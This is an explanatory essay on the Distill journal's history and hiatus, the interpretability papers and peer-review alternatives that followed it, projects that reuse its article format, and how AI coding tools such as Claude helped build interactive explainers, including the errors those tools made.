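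*HeadVis* shows how browsing examples can mislead, and describes two attention heads whose behavior was established only by controlled tests. One head links the two pieces into which the model splits a year, such as "1" and "776". All the examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried the years systematically, the head responded strongly only up to 1986, a limit that was not visible in the figures. They tested another head on 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them did not. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own 98% of the time, but the pattern was hard to find when they went back to ordinary text.

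In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced that HeadVis was available on Neuronpedia, a public interpretability site, for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. However, the code Anthropic released does not let users enter their own sentences or rank all heads by how strongly they connect two given words. Luger and colleagues needed both functions to understand the head that picks out foreign cities.

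Anthropic has tried to make up for the lack of a journal by inviting comments. Gurnee and colleagues report that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words and reason with, in addition to a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compare this to the global workspace, a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain. Anthropic published three responses alongside the paper, in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

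Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, discussed the paper with Anthropic over several rounds while it was being revised. They objected that it had not shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters awareness. A later draft included a new analysis in which the early layers represented an ambiguous input as ambiguous and the later ones settled abruptly on one reading. A second group, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities and Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness and moral status in AI systems, thought the case for a workspace was still not conclusive, and Anthropic published that view too. Journal review can lead to similar revisions, but here Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could have stopped the paper from appearing.

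The third response, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, went further than most journal reviews by reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Nanda was persuaded that the representations exist, but not by all the finer details, some of which he suspects will not hold in other models. His review is more independent because he works for a competitor, although he also co-authored the first paper in the Anthropic thread.

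Another company, Goodfire, repeated the method behind the 2025 paper without being invited to comment on it. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, its researchers trained their own stand-in model, whose top prediction matched that of the model it imitates 59% of the time. This token accuracy was consistent with Anthropic's figures. They then applied the method to a task that requires a model to produce a number greater than another one. This was a sensible choice because earlier researchers had partly worked out the mechanism, so Goodfire could check its graphs against their findings. The replication supports the method, but it can't confirm what Anthropic found inside Claude, because only Anthropic can examine that model.

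## Why the journal stopped and who uses its format now

By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers and attracted more than a million unique readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each on Google Scholar, which would have put Distill in the top 2% of the journals in Journal Citation Reports. The editors called this comparison somewhat unfair, because it is easier to publish mostly influential papers when you publish very few. The 12 papers also had only about 276 citations in total, so one or two popular papers could account for many of them. The readership is more impressive, and suggests that many people wanted articles like these.

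The editors had debated whether they were publishing too little. They decided that a small, "bespoke" journal was fine as long as its articles were outstanding, because they saw its main purpose as legitimizing unusual research and showing others what was possible.

### The editors' hours

Most researchers lacked the design skills for a Distill article, so the editors, who were volunteers with full-time research jobs, mentored them. This could take 20 to 80 hours per article. At 50 hours each, 12 papers would have taken 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. The editors had far more work than they could handle, and some authors waited a long time for an indecisive review.

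In the 2018 update, Distill's editors announced a new review policy and said they would move from mentoring individual authors to forms of help that could reach more people. They also planned to recruit more editors and expand slowly into other disciplines. Limiting the journal to machine learning had restricted them to the few people who worked in that field and also liked this style of communication.

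The mentoring shrank after that but never stopped. Three years later each article still required significant work from the editors.

### Why the editors gave up on a journal

On 2 July 2021 the editorial team announced a one-year hiatus, with the option to extend it. The essay *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021), drafted by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam, explains the decision.

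They began with the theory behind the journal, which was that its formal status would earn academic credit for unusual articles and so lead more people to produce them.

After four years the editors no longer believed this. In their experience, more liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and publication in a journal did not persuade the more conservative ones. They had also come to think that the main obstacles for authors were the effort an article took and the unusual combination of scientific and design expertise it needed, rather than the lack of a venue.

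The claim about institutions is an impression, and the editors cite no survey of hiring or promotion committees. An author turned down for a job because of a web article would have had little reason to tell them. The claim about effort and skill has better support, because the editors had spent dozens of hours per article supplying the skills that authors lacked.

The journal also turned out to be a poor way to provide mentoring. Mentors are most useful early in a project and can choose whom to help, but journal editors receive drafts from anyone who submits them, after the foundations are already set. An editor might spend weeks helping an author and then have to reject the article, which was hard on both of them.

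Some editors contributed so much to articles that authors offered them co-authorship. This would have been a fair reward, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently. Even if a colleague took over the decision, critics could count the article as another one written by an editor.

### The criticism of editors as authors

Kent Anderson had already counted the journal's authors in The Scholarly Kitchen in 2018 and found that most worked at Google. Olah and Carter had called Distill an independent organisation, but Anderson could find no record of it as a separate legal entity, and Google owned its web domain. He advised the editors to separate the journal from the company and to add an editorial board and a layer of management. When a reader pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had also published house journals, Anderson replied that those journals carried their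 companies' names. He had emailed questions to the editors and an adviser before publishing but received no answer.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, defended Distill. He called The Scholarly Kitchen largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies and thought Anderson's real problem was that people already took Distill seriously without what publishers provide.

The editors replied in the hiatus essay that few people were excited about making interactive articles, and that those who were had become editors, in some cases after publishing in Distill. A "non-trivial fraction" of the articles therefore naturally came from the editorial team. The editors considered these articles a good thing about the journal and suspected that for every critic there were many happy readers who said nothing. Even so, they had avoided publishing several articles by editors that they thought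 were valuable, because of how it would look.

This reply explains why so many authors were editors, but it doesn't address Anderson's concern about independent review, because happy readers are not evidence of it. The editors responded by no longer claiming to be a neutral journal. They reasoned that if a useful article looked corrupt only because its author helped run the journal, then a journal might be the wrong structure.

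These conflicting roles also contributed to burnout among several volunteers. The editors partly blamed their standards, which they could never fully meet. By 2021 their reviews had become slow and much like an ordinary journal's, and the editors were no longer sure the reviews were worth the authors' time.

Distill's editors considered handing the journal over to other people, but they felt protective of its "weird and idiosyncratic vision" and preferred to preserve it as it was. They also worried that its existence discouraged others from starting something better. Four years later, Oderinwale found that Distill still had no successor.

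### The case for self-publication

The editors expected most articles of this kind to appear on their authors' own websites. Distill had given authors from different institutions a neutral place to publish, but the editors thought a separate website for each paper was a simpler way to do this. David Ha and his collaborators had made such websites with Distill's template.

In their larger argument, the editors accepted that journal peer review can catch errors, filter out weak papers and give junior researchers feedback, but doubted that it was the best way to do any of these. Most papers interest only a handful of researchers, and journals ask those same people to review them. The editors suspected that reviewers would do more good by focusing on important or controversial papers. When Distill published discussions of a much-debated paper, reviewers put in "orders of magnitude more energy"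 than usual, because they thought the paper mattered and expected credit for their comments.

The editors also liked the informal review that many papers go through before submission. Authors have a strong reason to organise it quickly, and colleagues can concentrate on improving the paper because they don't have to accept or reject it.

This works best for people who have willing and knowledgeable colleagues. A student at a small university may have none, and friends may be reluctant to tell an author that the main result is wrong. Readers don't reliably give feedback after publication either. Oderinwale notes that most papers on alphaXiv, a site where anyone can comment on preprints, have no comments.

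Self-publication also leaves the problem of credit largely as it was in 2017. Oderinwale points out that Google Scholar tends to favour PDFs in scholarly journals, and that registering a permanent identifier with CrossRef requires fees, stable hosting and regular upkeep. Anthropic can publish its Transformer Circuits Thread without a journal because the company is well known and pays its researchers. The founders had wanted a journal for junior academics, who are in a much weaker position because they need publications to get a job.

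### Who uses the format now

The template has lasted better than the journal. Other projects have copied Distill's code and look more often than its editorial standards.

| Project | Distill's code | Distill's look | Review for clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR blog post track | Its tags and layout classes | Yes, with limits on scripts | Yes, by anonymous reviewers |
| al-folio | The same, in an optional layout | For pages that use the layout | No |
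| Distill for R Markdown | Yes, with credit to Google | Yes, and users can change the theme | No |
| Hugging Face's template | Its own components instead | Similar | No, but it comes with writing tips |

ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, has accepted blog posts since 2022. In *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, the track's founders, Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues, thought Distill had reached only a small part of the community because it had no link to a big conference. They expected ICLR's endorsement to win blog posts wider recognition, which is close to the theory that Distill's editors had abandoned. They agreed with the editors about the effort involved, saying that Distill's intricate visualisations were daunting for most authors and that a video or an animated image was sometimes enough.

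The organisers still hold this view. In ICLR's 2026 call for blog posts, they give Distill's "100+ hours" as an example of the heavily engineered work they want to avoid, and they ask for ideas and clear writing instead of dynamic visualisations. Yet the posts look like Distill articles. Authors following the instructions in ICLR's *A more open process* put "layout: distill" at the top of the file. ICLR's *Sample Blog Post* demonstrates the hover citations and margin notes, and repeats the guide's advice about naming people almost word for word. Authors can include interactive charts exported from a plotting tool, but ICLR allows no extra JavaScript, which probably rules out a custom diagram like Gabriel Goh's.

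ICLR is also the only one of the four to have kept reviewing posts for clarity. Bubeck and colleagues listed "clarity and pedagogy of the exposition" among the qualities reviewers would judge, along with new insights and attempts to reproduce or extend experiments. ICLR used the same wording in its 2025 call. The 2026 call has no such list, but anonymous reviewers still assess the posts.

The track has stricter rules on self-promotion than Distill had. At first, authors could not write about work from their own institution. Now they must declare that conflict of interest, and may not use a post to advertise their own or their laboratory's past publications.

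ICLR built the track's website with al-folio, a free theme for academics' personal sites. By May 2024 people had copied its code 10,480 times on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Many of these people probably wanted only a home page and a list of publications, so the number who have written an article in the Distill layout is likely much smaller.

Distill for R Markdown is older than the hiatus. Posit, then called RStudio, which makes software for the statistical language R, released version 1.0 in December 2020. The package's credits list Google as a contributor and copyright holder, with a link to Distill's guide. People who analyse data in R can use the package to produce articles with hover footnotes, asides and citation data for Google Scholar without writing any HTML, and the articles don't have to meet any standard of explanation. Posit says the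 package also works well for bagel instructions, and its announcement uses children's experiments from the broadcaster PBS as an example.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, makes the most explicit claim to continue Distill's work. In *Bringing paper to life*, Thibaud Frere places the company's 2025 template in "the direct continuity of Distill". The first version of that guide recommended four Distill articles as inspiration, including the activation atlas. The current version instead shows articles made with the template, such as a long playbook on training language models.

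Frere's template is easier to use than Distill's later one because authors write in Markdown, a simple text format. It also produces a PDF automatically, which makes articles easier to print. Frere advises authors to explain each symbol when it first appears and to keep each section to one idea. He includes a poster for choosing types of chart and a tool that simulates colour blindness, so his guide covers some of what Distill had planned for its style guide. However, nobody checks whether authors follow the advice. The code also needs upkeep, as one of the guide's sample charts has been replaced by the message "Embed not found".

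### What AI tools change

Frere's guide has a section on "vibe coding" charts, or describing a chart to an AI system and letting it write the program. The template includes a file of instructions for coding agents. An author names a data file, lists its columns, asks for a chart in D3 and then requests small adjustments. Frere marks the section as a work in progress, but it addresses the lack of programming skill among many of Distill's authors.

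The programmer Simon Willison's experience suggests that such tools can go further than standard charts. In *Interactive explanations*, he describes trying to understand a word cloud program that Claude had written for him in early 2026. Claude reported that the program used "Archimedean spiral placement", which did not help him much. A written walkthrough of the code helped him understand its structure. The method finally became clear when he asked for an animation, in which a box for each word moves outward in a spiral until it no longer overlaps the words already placed. The following month, for *Merge State Visualizer* (2026), he gave Claude 470 lines of another programmer's code and had it build an interactive page showing how the algorithms worked.

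Willison was making explanations mainly for himself. The University of New Mexico's *How these artifacts were made* (2026) gives a fuller account of making them for other people. Working evenings and weekends that April, one faculty member built seven interactive explainers about language models in two weeks using Claude, which wrote the code and most of the text. Even at eight hours a day, this would be 112 hours, or 16 for each explainer, compared with the 100 or more that Distill's authors often needed for one article. The comparison is loose, because the explainers covered known ideas for a general audience and had no journal review, but the difference is large.

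Some programming remained. To show how training changes a model, the faculty member had to get two versions of the same model running on a home computer, and spent a long time dealing with incompatible software and too little memory. Claude suggested comparing models from two different families instead, but the faculty member refused because any difference might then have come from the family and not from the training.

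AI tools have removed less of the design work. Willison thought Claude Opus 4.6, the model he used, had "quite good taste" in explanatory animations, but in New Mexico, Claude twice got the scale wrong on a chart of bias in word associations. The first version exaggerated the gaps within each row, and the second exaggerated them further by starting the bars at about 0.53 instead of zero. The mistakes became obvious only when someone looked at the finished chart. The seven explainers also had different colours, layouts and citation styles, and making them consistent took another full day.

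Anthropic's *Build interactive diagram tools* leaves much of the design to the user. It recommends treating the prompt as a design brief that includes the user's aesthetic standards. Its example prompt, for an anatomy explorer, tells Claude to use accurate existing illustrations and not to draw its own.

The most serious errors in the New Mexico project were misunderstandings. In one test, a model with a small context window (the amount of text it can read at once) failed questions about the beginning of a long poem. Claude confidently said that the software had cut off the end of the poem. The faculty member noticed that the model could answer questions about the ending, and the documentation confirmed that the software had dropped the beginning. The wrong explanation would have affected every result in that part of the explainer.

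In the explainer on attention, Claude described one attention head as linking adjectives to nouns in one sentence and verbs to objects in another. The faculty member saw that the head just attended to the next word, which in English is often the noun or the object. The review also required colleagues who knew Arabic and Mandarin, who found translations that a native speaker would be unlikely to use. The account advises other teachers to plan for this work, because the AI "cannot do that review for you".

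These accounts describe models from the first months of 2026, and later models may make fewer such mistakes. Both were written by people who chose to use the tools, and neither includes a test of whether readers learned anything. On this evidence, AI can do much of the programming and some of the design, but the author still needs to understand the subject well enough to catch a plausible error.

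Claude also contributed ideas. It suggested describing a context window as "a stage you set, not a bucket you fill", which became the theme of that explainer. After the correction, it rewrote the passage on the attention head to show how English word order lets a very simple rule pick out many adjectives and their nouns. Goh had found the gaps in his understanding of momentum by building the diagram himself. The faculty member made a similar discovery while checking a figure Claude had built, so an author who hands over the programming can still learn from the figure if they examine it closely.
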